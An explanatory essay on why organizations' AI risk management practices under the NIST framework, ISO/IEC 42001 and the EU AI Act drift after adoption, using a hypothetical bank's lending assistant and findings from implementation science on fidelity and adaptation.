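# Why AI risk management frameworks degrade between adoption and practice

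## What AI risk frameworks ask of the organizations that use AI

An AI risk management framework is a published set of steps for finding, measuring and reducing the risks of AI systems. The best known in the United States comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, jointly publish another, ISO/IEC 42001. The European Union's AI Act is a law, but for the companies it covers it works much like the others, as a list of things to set up, do and keep doing.

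Organizations that adopt an AI risk framework often carry out only part of it, or carry it out only for a while. The same happens in medicine, where hospitals adopt checklists and clinics adopt treatment programs, but what staff do some years later can differ considerably from the manual. Researchers in implementation science study how people deliver, change and maintain such programs after adoption. Most of the field's vocabulary also applies to AI risk frameworks.

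### Deployers and developers

A deployer is an organization that uses an AI system in its own work, usually one that someone else built. The AI Act, as quoted by the German engineering association VDE, defines a deployer as any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for private use. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

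An AI system's developer holds the training data and test results, and decides when the model changes. The deployer has the outputs, the instructions for use and whatever the contract entitles it to. But the deployer also knows who the customers are, how rushed the staff are, whether anyone reads the output before acting on it, and what happens to a person after a wrong decision. Only the deployer can therefore carry out some framework steps, and it needs documentation from the developer to carry out others.

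Under the AI Act, a deployer can also become a provider, which happens when it turns a general-purpose chatbot to a high-risk use such as credit scoring. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, requires the original provider to give the new one technical documentation, an account of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. That duty doesn't apply if the original provider had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so a deployer that does this anyway can end up with a provider's duties but without the documentation.

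In the United States, the division of labor is less settled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people on how to respond when AI systems fail or are attacked. (SI stands for "super intelligence", a term some US agencies now use for AI, following an October 2026 executive order.) The remaining work NIST lists includes clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users.

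### A lender with an AI assistant

In a hypothetical example, the board of a mid-sized US bank with an Irish subsidiary votes in January 2026 to follow the NIST framework. In February, the bank gives its personal loan underwriters in both countries an assistant built on a large language model and bought from a vendor. For each application, the assistant reads the payslips, bank statements and credit file, writes a one-page summary, and drafts a recommendation with reasons. The underwriter makes the decision.

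*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) tests the NIST framework in a similar setting in consumer lending. The study compared an underwriting assistant of this kind with a conventional machine-learning model that scores applicants. A language model played four roles at the lender, from enterprise executive down to system owner, and applied the framework to three hard cases. Five runs of each combination of system, role and case produced 120 answers, which a language model then graded. The simulated staff could generally turn the framework's language into tasks for their own roles. The framework fitted the scoring model more cleanly than it fitted the assistant. No real lender took part, so the results are better evidence of how the framework applies to a scenario than of how banks behave.

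Simons and Broniatowski's more durable contribution is their argument that governance should cover the system in use, meaning the AI tool together with the workflow, people, incentives and authority around it. Suppose that underwriters in one of the lender's offices read the payslips first and the assistant's summary second, while those in another office read only the summary and sign. The risks would differ even though the software is identical, and a test of the software alone would miss the difference.

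### NIST: four functions, no obligation

NIST divides its framework into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and those functions into 72 smaller outcomes. Organizations can read most of the outcomes as tasks.

Govern covers the policies, roles and accountability that everything else depends on. One of its tasks (Govern 1.6) is to keep an inventory of AI systems. The lender's inventory is a spreadsheet that lists each tool, its owner and the date of its last review.

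In the Map function, an organization works out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under Map 3.5, it defines, assesses and documents how people will oversee the system. The lender plans for a second underwriter to decide 50 applications afresh each month, without seeing the assistant's draft, and for the head of underwriting to compare the two sets of decisions.

The Measure function covers testing and tracking. Within it, Measure 2.4 covers monitoring how a system behaves in production. To do this, the lender runs the assistant each month on 200 closed files in which staff have checked the income and debt figures by hand, and counts the errors.

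In the Manage function, the organization acts on the findings. Manage 2.4 calls for a working mechanism to disengage or shut down a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and for people who know that doing so is their job. The lender's policy assigns this job to the head of credit risk.

The lender chose the numbers 50 and 200 itself. NIST describes the framework as non-sector-specific and "use-case agnostic", and it contains no sample sizes or pass marks. This flexibility lets both a hospital and a bank use it, but it also lets two organizations follow the same task and do very different amounts of work.

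NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes the framework as voluntary, and NIST issues no certificate for following it. The current version is 1.0, from January 2023. A companion profile from July 2024 proposes actions for generative AI, including the lender's assistant. NIST is revising the main document. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to a notice above the text of *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023).

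Although the frameworks are voluntary, examiners may still review how a bank uses AI. This autumn the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a guide to banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. The guide (OCC, 2026) lists sixteen components, including human oversight, testing, performance monitoring and vendor risk, and presents its suggestions under each as illustrative. The OCC's existing principles on model risk cover only models that are neither generative nor agentic (able to take actions on their own), so the lender's assistant falls under the newer guide. The OCC suggests that banks rank a system by the consequences of failure, how much agency they have given it and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less, since a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an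 advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. The lender would like to say that its assistant only drafts, but whether that is true depends on what the underwriters do with the drafts.

### ISO/IEC 42001: a cycle and a certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, processes and reviews through which an organization runs its AI work. It follows the plan-do-check-act cycle also used in ISO's standards on quality and information security. In the planning stage, the organization defines the scope of the system, assesses risks, and chooses controls with the help of an annex that lists 38. It records which controls it chose or left out, and why. It then runs the controls and checks the system through monitoring, internal audits and a review by top management. Finally, it corrects the problems the checks found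 and starts the cycle again.

One requirement is to assess how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. The organization has to repeat this impact assessment at planned intervals and when it faces a significant change. The lender, for example, would ask how a wrong summary affects an applicant, and ask again when the vendor proposes a new model.

No law in the United States or the EU requires a lender to hold the certificate, but an organization that wants one can hire an independent certification body to audit it. A certificate normally lasts three years, with surveillance audits during that time. The organization chooses what the certificate covers, so the lender could include its personal-loan business and leave out car loans. The certificate applies only to the management system, not to the accuracy or fairness of any particular AI tool.

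It also doesn't settle anything under EU law. Providers of high-risk systems get a legal presumption of compliance if they follow "harmonised" European standards, but those standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an update from this October, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one such standard, on quality management for organizations that provide AI systems, and they are still developing the rest.

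### The EU AI Act: binding, and mostly not yet

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as an example of a high-risk use. The lender's Irish subsidiary uses its assistant to draft judgments on whether individuals should get credit, so it should expect this use to be classed as high-risk.

Deployers of high-risk systems find most of their duties in a single article. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must:

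- use the system in line with its instructions and monitor how it operates
- make sure the input data is relevant and representative, as far as they control it
- keep the automatic logs that are under their control for at least six months
- suspend use and report to the provider or distributor and the authorities if they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions
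- tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

The lender's most telling duty concerns oversight. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. An underwriter who has ten minutes per file and needs a manager's signature to depart from the assistant's recommendation arguably has the training but lacks the authority and support. Entering that underwriter's name under "human oversight" on a form would not meet the duty.

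If EU financial law already regulates a financial institution's internal governance, complying with those rules counts as fulfilling the monitoring duty. Lenders that use AI to score individuals' credit must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. Since the summer's amendment, they may reuse the relevant parts of a data protection assessment, and the EU's AI Office must supply a questionnaire template.

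None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The amendment, dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, postponed the start of Article 26 without changing its text. The European Parliament and Council cited missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay. According to the National Law Review, credit assessment is among the uses covered by the delay.

| AI Act duties of deployers | Start date |
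|---|---|
| Support for staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, with softer wording since July 2026 |
| High-risk duties for stand-alone uses such as credit scoring (Articles 26 and 27) | 2 December 2027, formerly 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, formerly 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

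So in December 2026 the lender's main duty under the Act for its assistant is to support AI literacy, and this duty has become fairly light. Deployers once had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they have to take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. Ordinary credit and data-protection law still applies to the lender.

If a high-risk system is already in use when the rules start, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must meet the 2030 deadline regardless.) The lender's assistant went live in February 2026, so it could stay outside the high-risk rules well past December 2027, until the vendor rebuilds it. A change only in how heavily the underwriters rely on the tool would not bring it under the rules.

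### Terms from implementation science

Adoption is the formal decision to follow a framework. The lender completed adoption when its board voted in January, before anyone had opened a spreadsheet. Implementation comes next. *The dynamic sustainability framework* (Chambers, Glasgow and Stange, 2013) defines it as the process of putting an evidence-based intervention to use in a setting.

Fidelity is the degree to which people deliver a program as its designers intended. Measuring it requires a fairly exact statement of what the designers intended. Treatment manuals provide one, but the NIST framework mostly does not, which is why the lender had to set its own figure of 50 files a month. Anyone who scores the lender's fidelity will in practice score it against the lender's own written version of the task, so a lender that writes an easy version will score well.

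Adaptation is a deliberate change to a program to fit a setting. A small team at the lender that handles few loans adapts the procedure if it decides to do its second readings quarterly and records its reasons. If the team just ends up doing them every few months, its practice has departed from the written procedure without anyone choosing the change. Implementation researchers call departures from the procedure "program drift" when they expect them to lower the program's benefit. "Voltage drop" is the expected fall in a program's benefit as it moves from trials into ordinary use. Chambers and his co-authors reject both expectations, and whether local change does harm is one of the main disputes in the field.

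Sustainment is the continued use of a practice after the initial effort to introduce it. Chambers and colleagues distinguish it from sustainability, the extent to which a program keeps delivering its intended benefits after outside support ends. An organization can achieve sustainment without sustainability by faithfully repeating a practice that is no longer useful.

The vocabulary of implementation science fits AI imperfectly because the field developed around interventions with evidence behind them, often from clinical trials. NIST wrote its framework through workshops, drafts and public comment. That is a reasonable way to write a framework, but it provides no trial result against which to measure a voltage drop, and high fidelity to the framework does not prove lower risk.

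### Four gaps that share a name

People use "degradation" for at least four largely unrelated situations in which an organization does less than its policy suggests, and by November 2026 the lender is in all four.

The policy names the head of credit risk as the person who can switch the assistant off, but only the IT department has the access rights. Nobody has written a procedure for doing it or worked out how the underwriters would get through a day's applications without the tool. Strictly speaking, this step hasn't degraded, because it was never put into practice. The problem lies in the launch, so looking for what went wrong over time would be a mistake.

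**A step may cover only some systems.** In June the car-loan team got a similar assistant through an update to its loan software. Nobody added it to the inventory, so only personal loans get the second readings and the monthly accuracy test. An auditor's findings will depend on which loans the auditor samples, and a bank-wide average would not describe either team accurately.

The personal-loan team did its 50 second readings every month from February to May. Then a backlog built up and managers moved the reviewers onto it. The count fell to 44 in June, 31 in July, 20 in August, 12 in September, 5 in October and none in November. This is a failure of sustainment, the only one of the four failures that matches the everyday meaning of degradation. It is easy to miss in a yearly total. The team completed 312 of 500 planned readings, a little over 60%, and a team that did about 31 every month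 would report nearly the same figure.

A risk management step can continue unchanged after the AI system has changed. The lender has run its accuracy test on 200 closed files every month. In August the vendor replaced the underlying model, and the assistant began drafting the letters that tell refused applicants why they were refused. The test still checks only income and debt figures, and the assistant still passes, but no one checks the letters. Judged against the procedure the lender wrote in January, fidelity and sustainment are both perfect, but the lender has not adapted the procedure to the assistant's new task. ISO/IEC 42001 addresses this case by requiring a new impact assessment when there is a significant change, provided that somebody at the lender reads the vendor's release notes and counts the change as significant.

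The change can also come from the people who use the assistant. Simons and Broniatowski made "workflow drift and overreliance" one of their three hard cases. At the lender, underwriters might open the payslips for nearly every file in February, but by November open them mainly when the summary looks odd. No vendor release note would record that change, and the accuracy test would return the same result in both months because it covers only the assistant.

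The four gaps are hard to tell apart on any single day. An inspector who visited the personal-loan team in November would find no second readings and no switch-off procedure, and the two absences would look alike. The inspector would need the dated counts from the spring to see that the second readings had once worked.

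## The view that frameworks fail because their core steps are skipped

The simplest explanation for what happened to the lender's second readings is that the staff stopped doing a part the program needs in order to work. Implementation researchers call such a part a core or essential component. They think it produces the program's effect, so dropping it removes the benefit. If this explanation is right, the lender should protect the reviewers' time, train them, check their work and get back to 50 files a month, and it has no reason to rewrite its procedure to suit a backlog.

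### The case for fidelity

Dean Fixsen's *Fidelity, not adaptation, is essential for implementation* (2025) is the firmest recent defense of this view. Fixsen starts from experiments, in which a researcher who claims that doing one thing leads to another has to show that somebody did the first thing. This is fairly easy with a pill but harder with family therapy, because two therapists with the same manual can say and do quite different things. A fidelity score measures whether the essential components of a treatment were present, and how strongly.

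His best example is an evaluation of Functional Family Therapy, a treatment for young offenders and their families, in Washington State. The state's policy institute followed up 427 families a year after treatment by 25 therapists. Among youths whose therapist ranked in the top fifth for fidelity, 8% had reoffended, compared with 34% in the bottom fifth. The difference is large, but each group had only about five therapists, and those who follow a manual closely may also be better at the job in other ways.

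Fixsen also proposes that any fidelity score should correlate with outcomes at 0.70 or better, which means it accounts for about half of the variation in them. The Washington scores correlated at -0.61 (negative because higher fidelity went with less crime), and a study of insomnia therapy that he cites found a correlation of 0.30. *Reconceptualizing Intervention Integrity* (Power, Blom-Hoffman and colleagues, 2005) describes a 1993 meta-analysis that found correlations from 0.51 to 0.58. Fidelity therefore tracks outcomes in these programs, sometimes quite closely, but none of these correlations meets Fixsen's threshold.

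Partial delivery may bring less than a proportional share of the benefit. Fixsen, Van Dyke and Blase (2026), in *A general framework for fidelity assessment*, cite a study in which children's behavior changed significantly only when staff came close to high fidelity, and they suggest that the benefit may appear only above about 80% fidelity. If AI oversight worked the same way, the lender's 312 readings out of a planned 500 would have brought much less than 62% of the benefit. But it may not, because a single second reading can catch an error even if the other 49 are skipped.

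Fixsen calls for "a science of implementation, not a science of adaptation". His disagreement with the advocates of adaptation is largely about who should find out which components of a program matter. He argues that telling each clinic to tailor a program leaves thousands of users to do "the work the developers were unwilling or unable to do". He thinks developers should do this work before release by watching about five users try the program, changing it to address what goes wrong, and testing the new version with another five. After that, users may vary whatever isn't essential.

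When staff fall short, Fixsen would change the support around them. Before a trial of water, sanitation and nutrition programs in Bangladesh, the community health workers' fidelity scores ranged from 30% to 60%. The researchers gave them extra support and ran the experiment only after the scores had risen to between 86% and 93%. He also cites the Teaching-Family Model, a treatment program for young offenders in group homes. At first, only 15% of 84 homes sustained the program for five years or more. After the organizations running the homes set up their own implementation teams, 83% of 219 homes did. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may explain some of the improvement.

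### What a fidelity score should contain

Before Fixsen, Dane and Schneider (1998) also found that researchers rarely checked fidelity. Their review, *Program integrity in primary and early secondary prevention*, covered 162 studies of prevention programs published between 1980 and 1994. Only 39 had a specified procedure for documenting fidelity, and only 13 of those used the data when analyzing results. Lower adherence was often associated with poorer outcomes. Dane and Schneider also divided fidelity into five dimensions, which apply fairly easily to the lender's second readings.

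| Dimension | Meaning | Question for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Whether staff deliver the parts the program specifies | Does the second underwriter decide without seeing the assistant's draft? |
| Exposure | How many sessions, how long and how often | How many files a month? |
| Quality of delivery | How skilled and prepared the staff are | Does the second underwriter work through the payslips or skim them? |
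| Participant responsiveness | How engaged the recipients are | Do the first underwriters take any notice when the two decisions differ? |
| Program differentiation | Which features set the program apart | How does a second reading differ from a manager's ordinary sign-off? |

Carroll, Patterson and colleagues (2007) rearranged this list in *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity*. In their model, measuring fidelity means measuring adherence, which has four parts: content, coverage, frequency and duration. At the lender, content means making an independent decision on each file and comparing the two decisions. Coverage means that every team with an assistant takes part, frequency means 50 files a month, and duration means continuing as long as the assistant is in use. The lender fell short on coverage in June, when the car-loan team got its own assistant. It also fell short on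 frequency that month, and on duration by November.

Four further factors, which Carroll and colleagues call moderators, make adherence easier or harder: the program's complexity, the support staff receive, the quality of their delivery, and whether staff and recipients think the program is worth the effort. The evidence for these was uneven in 2007. One study found that family doctors were almost twice as likely to follow clear, detailed recommendations as vague ones, though it relied on the doctors' own reports. No study had yet measured how much manuals, training and feedback affect fidelity. The finding about vague recommendations suggests that people are less likely to follow a framework that leaves them to set every number.

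Fixsen, Van Dyke and Blase reject the part of this model that counts coverage toward fidelity. They argue that coverage results from rolling a program out and isn't one of its essential components. They would score the context staff work in, the content staff deliver and how competently staff deliver it. By this definition, the personal-loan team could earn a high score in a month when the car-loan team did nothing. That may be sensible for judging a therapist, but a definition that includes coverage seems more useful for an AI framework, because the system that causes harm may well be one that nobody listed.

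Fixsen and colleagues also exclude staff self-reports, and they accept written records only after someone has shown that the records match behavior. A school reading program described by Power and colleagues shows why. The tutors reported carrying out every component, but observers saw rates of 46% to 83%, depending on the component.

A second program in the same school district is closer to what worries the fidelity camp about AI governance. Lunchtime assistants had to ask young children to point out the fruit and vegetables in their lunch, praise them for eating these foods, and give stickers to those who did. Observers saw stickers given out at 85% of lunches, but the assistants tied them to eating at only 46% of lunches and praised anyone for eating at only 19%. Children often asked for their stickers after the food was gone, when the assistants no longer knew who had eaten what. The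 assistants therefore carried out the visible part of the program more often than the part meant to change behavior, even though they liked the program, rating it 5.4 out of 6.

Something similar seems to have happened to the surgical safety checklist, a list of points that an operating team confirms aloud at three moments in an operation. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anesthetists across Canada. Most said they had modified the checklist considerably, often to fit existing routines, such as who had to be present for each part. Gagliardi and colleagues concluded that these changes removed the conversation between team members at key moments, which they regard as essential. The 51 came from more than 900 people invited, so the interviews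 can't show how common this was. The researchers also concluded that nobody yet knew which parts of the checklist a hospital can safely change, even though surgeons have studied it far more closely than anyone has studied an AI framework.

### Which steps of an AI framework might be core

Applying the fidelity view to AI requires naming the core components, which NIST hasn't done. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist", and some organizations may select from among the outcomes. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts more than two hundred additional suggested actions in the companion profile for generative AI.

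One way to draw up a shortlist is to pick the outcomes that the others depend on. A company can't test a system it doesn't know it has, and testing doesn't help if nobody can act on the results. By that standard, seven of NIST's 72 outcomes look like reasonable candidates.

| Candidate core step | NIST outcome | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an inventory of AI systems | Govern 1.6 | No other step reaches a missing system |
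| Estimate how likely and how large the impacts are | Map 5.1 | Staff test what is easy to test |
| Test in conditions like those of real use | Measure 2.3 | The lender relies on the vendor's figures |
| Decide whether deployment should go ahead | Manage 1.1 | A bad test result changes nothing |
| Monitor the system in production | Measure 2.4 | Nobody notices a change after launch |
| Be able to switch the system off | Manage 2.4 | Staff can see a fault but can't stop it |
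| Track errors and tell the people affected | Manage 4.3 | The same error recurs, and applicants can't contest it |

This argument from logic makes a decent case that these steps are necessary, but it can't establish how much harm they prevent, or how well a company must do them to prevent any. It also doesn't show that the other 65 outcomes are dispensable. For instance, a company might need to involve people from different backgrounds in risk decisions to identify the right impacts in an impact assessment.

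Carroll and colleagues describe a better method, component analysis. Researchers collect fidelity scores and outcomes from many deliveries of the same program and work out which components are associated with good results. Using this method for AI would require a fair number of deployers willing to record which steps they carried out and what harm followed. No trial has shown which of NIST's outcomes matter. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) left evaluation of the whole framework to "future NIST activities".

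Carroll and colleagues say that staff should deliver the whole program if nobody knows which components are essential. But a NIST user can't easily follow that rule, because NIST lets each organization choose which outcomes make up its program. A lender that selects 20 of the 72 outcomes and one that selects them all are both using the framework as intended.

Even the steps that might count as core are less clearly defined than they seem. For example, NIST (2026), drawing on three workshops and a literature review, reported repeated calls for more guidance on how to monitor AI systems in production. Staff can also carry out tasks with little effect. At the simulated lender that Simons and Broniatowski studied, reducing risk proved harder than assigning the work.

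A more basic doubt is whether a framework should be judged step by step. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from disasters in other technologies, accepts that checklists and metrics are critical but argues that it matters more to build them into a whole risk management system that can find problems arising between an AI system and its surroundings. Each of the lender's seven steps could pass inspection while the underwriters gradually stop reading payslips. This doesn't excuse a lender that has skipped the inventory, but it is a reason not to treat seven completed steps as proof of safety.

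### A coverage calculation for the lender

Coverage is the easiest part of Carroll's model to quantify and the easiest to get wrong. Suppose a thorough search of the bank finds 40 AI systems in use. The inventory lists 30 of them, and staff have done impact assessments for 24 of those 30. Since then, all 40 systems have changed materially, through new models, tasks or users, and staff have reassessed 12 of the 24.

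| Step | Systems | Share of the 40 in use |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in the inventory | 30 | 75% |
| Assessed at least once | 24 | 60% |
| Assessed since the system changed | 12 | 30% |

Each step can only reach systems that got through the step before, so the shares multiply:

30/40 × 24/30 × 12/24 = 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.30

The risk team's dashboard covers only systems in the inventory and counts assessments regardless of their age. It shows 24 of 30 systems as assessed, so it reports that the bank has assessed 80% of its AI systems. A board member who reads this will probably assume that four in five systems are under control, but three in ten have a current assessment.

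The dashboard also rewards the wrong behavior. If the risk team finds the ten missing systems and lists them, the reported figure falls from 80% to 60%, even though the bank's risk management has improved. If someone instead deletes the six unassessed systems from the spreadsheet, the figure rises to 100%. The only fix is to take the denominator from a source other than the inventory, such as purchasing records.

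Twenty-eight of the bank's systems lack a current assessment, and a single coverage figure would hide that they need different remedies. The bank never found 10 of them, so it needs a better search. It listed 6 but never assessed them, possibly because staff lacked time. It assessed the other 12 before they changed, so it needs a way to alert the risk team when a vendor ships a new model.

The calculation gives a meeting-notes tool the same weight as a credit model. If the 12 current assessments happen to cover the systems behind most lending decisions, the bank is doing better than 30% suggests. The calculation also doesn't account for the content of the assessments, so one copied from last year's file counts as much as a careful one.

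### Is it worth following an unproven procedure?

Critics can fairly ask why fidelity to a procedure matters when nobody has shown that the procedure works. A weak program produces weak results even when staff deliver it faithfully. Fixsen and colleagues themselves cite a group problem-solving program for Syrian refugees in which fidelity reached 78% but depression and anxiety didn't improve. NIST's framework could be similarly weak. If so, raising the lender's fidelity from 30% to 100% would take staff time that might have gone into something better, such as reading the letters the assistant writes to refused applicants.

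The fidelity camp has a good reply, that nobody can find out without fidelity data. Suppose the lender's complaints about wrong refusals stay flat for a year. With current assessments for only 12 of 40 systems, that result is weak evidence about the framework, because the bank didn't really use it for most systems. Evaluators call it a Type III error to blame a program for a failure when staff never properly delivered it. If the lender had covered all 40 systems and complaints still hadn't changed, it would have learned something about the framework, and Fixsen's advice would be to re-examine the components. The refugee study was informative for the same reason.

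This reply justifies measuring fidelity and delivering the candidate steps well enough and long enough to test them, but not treating every departure as a fault. It also depends on someone measuring harm as well as activity. A bank that tracks its assessments but not its wrong refusals can tell how closely it followed the procedure, but not whether the procedure helped. A few steps need less proof than others. For example, a bank doesn't need a trial to justify knowing which AI systems it runs.

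By Fixsen's own standard, NIST is more at fault than the lender. He holds that nobody should expect a program to be usable in general practice until its developers have tested it on small groups of users, fixed it and found a fidelity score that predicts results. NIST held a public consultation, but that is different from watching, say, five banks attempt Map 5.1 and seeing where they get stuck. The current revision would be a convenient time for NIST to try such a test.

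## The view that frameworks must change to fit local use

The lender's staff have run their accuracy test every month, but since August it has not covered the letters the assistant writes to refused applicants. Advocates of adaptation worry about failures like this one, in which people keep following a procedure after conditions have changed. They would have the lender revise its procedure regularly, and can draw on fifty years of research, mostly from schools and clinics.

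### Mutual adaptation in American schools

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the US government gave school districts temporary money to try new practices. It assumed that more money and better ideas would lead fairly directly to better teaching. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied 293 of the resulting projects in 18 states between 1973 and 1978. The final volume, *Federal Programs Supporting Educational Change* (Berman and McLaughlin, 1978), describes how districts started the projects, carried them out and kept them going after the federal money stopped.

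*The Rand Change Agent Study Revisited* (McLaughlin, 1990) reports that school districts adopted many innovations, implemented few of them successfully and continued even fewer. Expensive projects did no better than cheap ones, and projects with essentially the same methods had different results in different places. Packaged management methods, outside consultants and one-off training sessions generally didn't work. The effective projects had gone through mutual adaptation, which *Innovations in Classroom Organization* (McLaughlin, 1975) defines as change over time in both the project and the institution. A bank that trims a framework to match its existing habits doesn't meet this definition, because only the framework has changed.

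Two of the projects, given the pseudonyms Eastown and Seaside, tried to introduce open education, in which children work alone or in small groups at "interest centers" around the room. They had similar resources, support and pupils. Eastown's teachers trained throughout the project, met regularly and wrote their own materials, and the project won national recognition a year before it was theoretically eligible. Seaside's money arrived late, so its teachers had no training beforehand, and outside experts gave nearly all the training that followed. Seaside's teachers bought rugs and rearranged the furniture, then went on teaching much as before. In many rooms nobody had changed the interest centers for six or seven months. A student teacher remarked that many colleagues taught in the new way only on visitors' day. McLaughlin thought many of the teachers sincerely believed they had made the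 change.

The comparison doesn't show that adaptation works better than fidelity to the original design. RAND judged success partly by how fully a district had carried out that design, which is close to measuring fidelity. None of its four criteria measured how much pupils learned, and most evaluations of open classrooms had found little evidence of academic gains. RAND's evidence therefore concerns whether a practice becomes established, not whether it is beneficial.

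McLaughlin later revised three of the study's conclusions. First, RAND had been too skeptical of outside developers. The 1982 DESSI study found that schools could reproduce programs from elsewhere with good results if they had enough outside help, had some freedom to adjust, and kept to the program's central strategies. Second, RAND had assumed that teachers responded mainly to official policy, but colleagues and professional networks may have mattered more to them from day to day. Third, RAND had put too much weight on initial enthusiasm. A federal program for disadvantaged pupils had required districts to evaluate their projects and involve parents, and local educators objected to both. After Congress dropped the requirements, parental involvement ended in all but a few districts, but local evaluation continued, mostly because districts had come to find it useful. A bank's staff may also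 come to value a step they first resisted, but only if it gives them information they want.

### Refitting a procedure as conditions change

Chambers and colleagues extend the argument to the years after launch. They object to the usual sequence in medicine, in which researchers perfect a treatment, set it down in a manual and then try to prevent deviations. In one national stop-smoking project, for example, experts gave local staff a manual of several hundred pages. Trials usually involve a narrow group of patients in favorable conditions, so following the trial's protocol exactly may not be best anywhere else. People who expect a "voltage drop", or a loss of benefit when a treatment moves into ordinary clinics, will also accept a poorer result there instead of looking for a version that works better. Chambers and colleagues offer the flu vaccine as a model, since its makers revise it each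 season to keep up with the virus.

Under their alternative, the Dynamic Sustainability Framework, sustaining a program means keeping three things suited to one another: the program, the setting where staff deliver it, and the wider system of regulators, markets and populations. All three keep changing, so an organization has to monitor them continuously and measure outcomes as part of its ordinary work. At the lender, the program is the set of checks on the assistant, the setting is the loan teams with their software and backlog, and the wider system includes the vendor and the regulators. Between June and August, the backlog grew, the EU postponed its high-risk duties, and the vendor replaced the model. The lender had written its procedure in January and had not set a date to review it.

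This is a sensible account of what went wrong, but the framework Chambers and colleagues propose has little direct evidence behind it. They set out seven tenets and recommend that researchers test them. One is that, other things being equal, refining a program should work better than enforcing its first version. They point to software, which tends to improve with each release. But software developers get bug reports, and a bank that doesn't track its wrong refusals could easily make its procedure worse when revising it.

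The two camps partly agree. Chambers and colleagues accept quality assurance where people know a program's core components, and Fixsen lets users vary everything outside that core. They disagree mainly about when anyone can know the core. Fixsen wants developers to establish it before release, whereas Chambers and colleagues think the best evidence comes only from use in varied settings. NIST's AI framework has no trial-tested original, so a deployer risks less by changing its steps than a clinic does by changing a proven therapy. But the deployer also has less evidence about which changes are improvements.

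### Function and form

A framework can allow some changes and rule out others by separating the purpose of a step from how staff carry it out. Researchers call the purpose the step's core function and the activities its form. *Improving Comparative Effectiveness Research of Complex Health Interventions* sets out standards from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, a US research funder, that require investigators to describe both. In a diabetes program, a function might be to make sure that patients and clinicians communicate about blood glucose readings taken at home, and its form could be a phone call or an app.

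*Adapting a complex health intervention guided by the core functions and forms* (Austad, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an English handout whose function is to help patients understand their illness. In a clinic where many patients prefer Spanish or have difficulty reading, the handout would not serve that function, but a translation, pictures or a recording could. Adhering strictly to the handout's form would therefore mean losing fidelity to its function.

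The same analysis works fairly well for the lender.

| Step and its function | Change of form that keeps the function | How the function could be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Second readings: find out whether underwriters simply follow the assistant | Choose files from every team and loan size | The second underwriter sees the draft first |
| Accuracy test: notice when the assistant's work gets worse | Add the refusal letters to the test | Keep the January test after the assistant's tasks change |
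| Switch-off: stop a faulty system quickly | Let the IT duty manager act on the risk head's call | Send the vendor a request and wait three days |

If the lender leaves its accuracy test unchanged, the test no longer serves its function. *Lost in translation* (2025), a paper on adapting health programs for speakers of minority languages, notes another advantage of this approach, which is that researchers can measure whether an adapted program achieves its function. The lender could, with permission, insert mistakes into ten refusal letters and count how many its revised test catches.

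Deciding what the functions are is difficult. Austad and colleagues wanted to adapt programs that help patients move from hospital to home, nearly all of which researchers had tested only on fluent English speakers. They drew up a list of functions from published studies, and a team of 13 patients, caregivers and hospital staff revised it and rated the resulting 15. The team asked for more time to deliberate, partly over the distinction between functions and forms. All 13 members were fluent in English, although the program was for patients who prefer another language. The ratings reflect the team's opinion of what is important, and a pilot test has yet to show whether these functions keep patients out of the hospital. A bank that asked its staff to name the functions of human oversight would have the same problem, and the answer might depend on whether underwriters were included.

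### Two changes to a fairness test

Suppose a savings bank uses an assistant like the lender's. The bank's procedure for testing fairness compares how often the assistant recommends approval for applicants under 62 and for those 62 or older. Staff take 100 closed files from each group and work out by hand which applicants met the bank's criteria.

| | Under 62 | 62 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 100 | 100 |
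| Assistant recommends approval | 60 | 60 |
| Applicant qualified, according to the hand check | 60 | 80 |
| Qualified, but assistant recommends refusal | 3 | 20 |

The approval rates are identical, so the assistant passes. But it recommends refusing 3 of 60 qualified younger applicants (5%) and 20 of 80 qualified older ones (25%), because it often overlooks pension income. The bank replaces the comparison of approval rates with a comparison of how often the assistant recommends refusing qualified applicants in each group. The new check differs in form but better serves the original function of finding out whether the assistant treats some groups worse.

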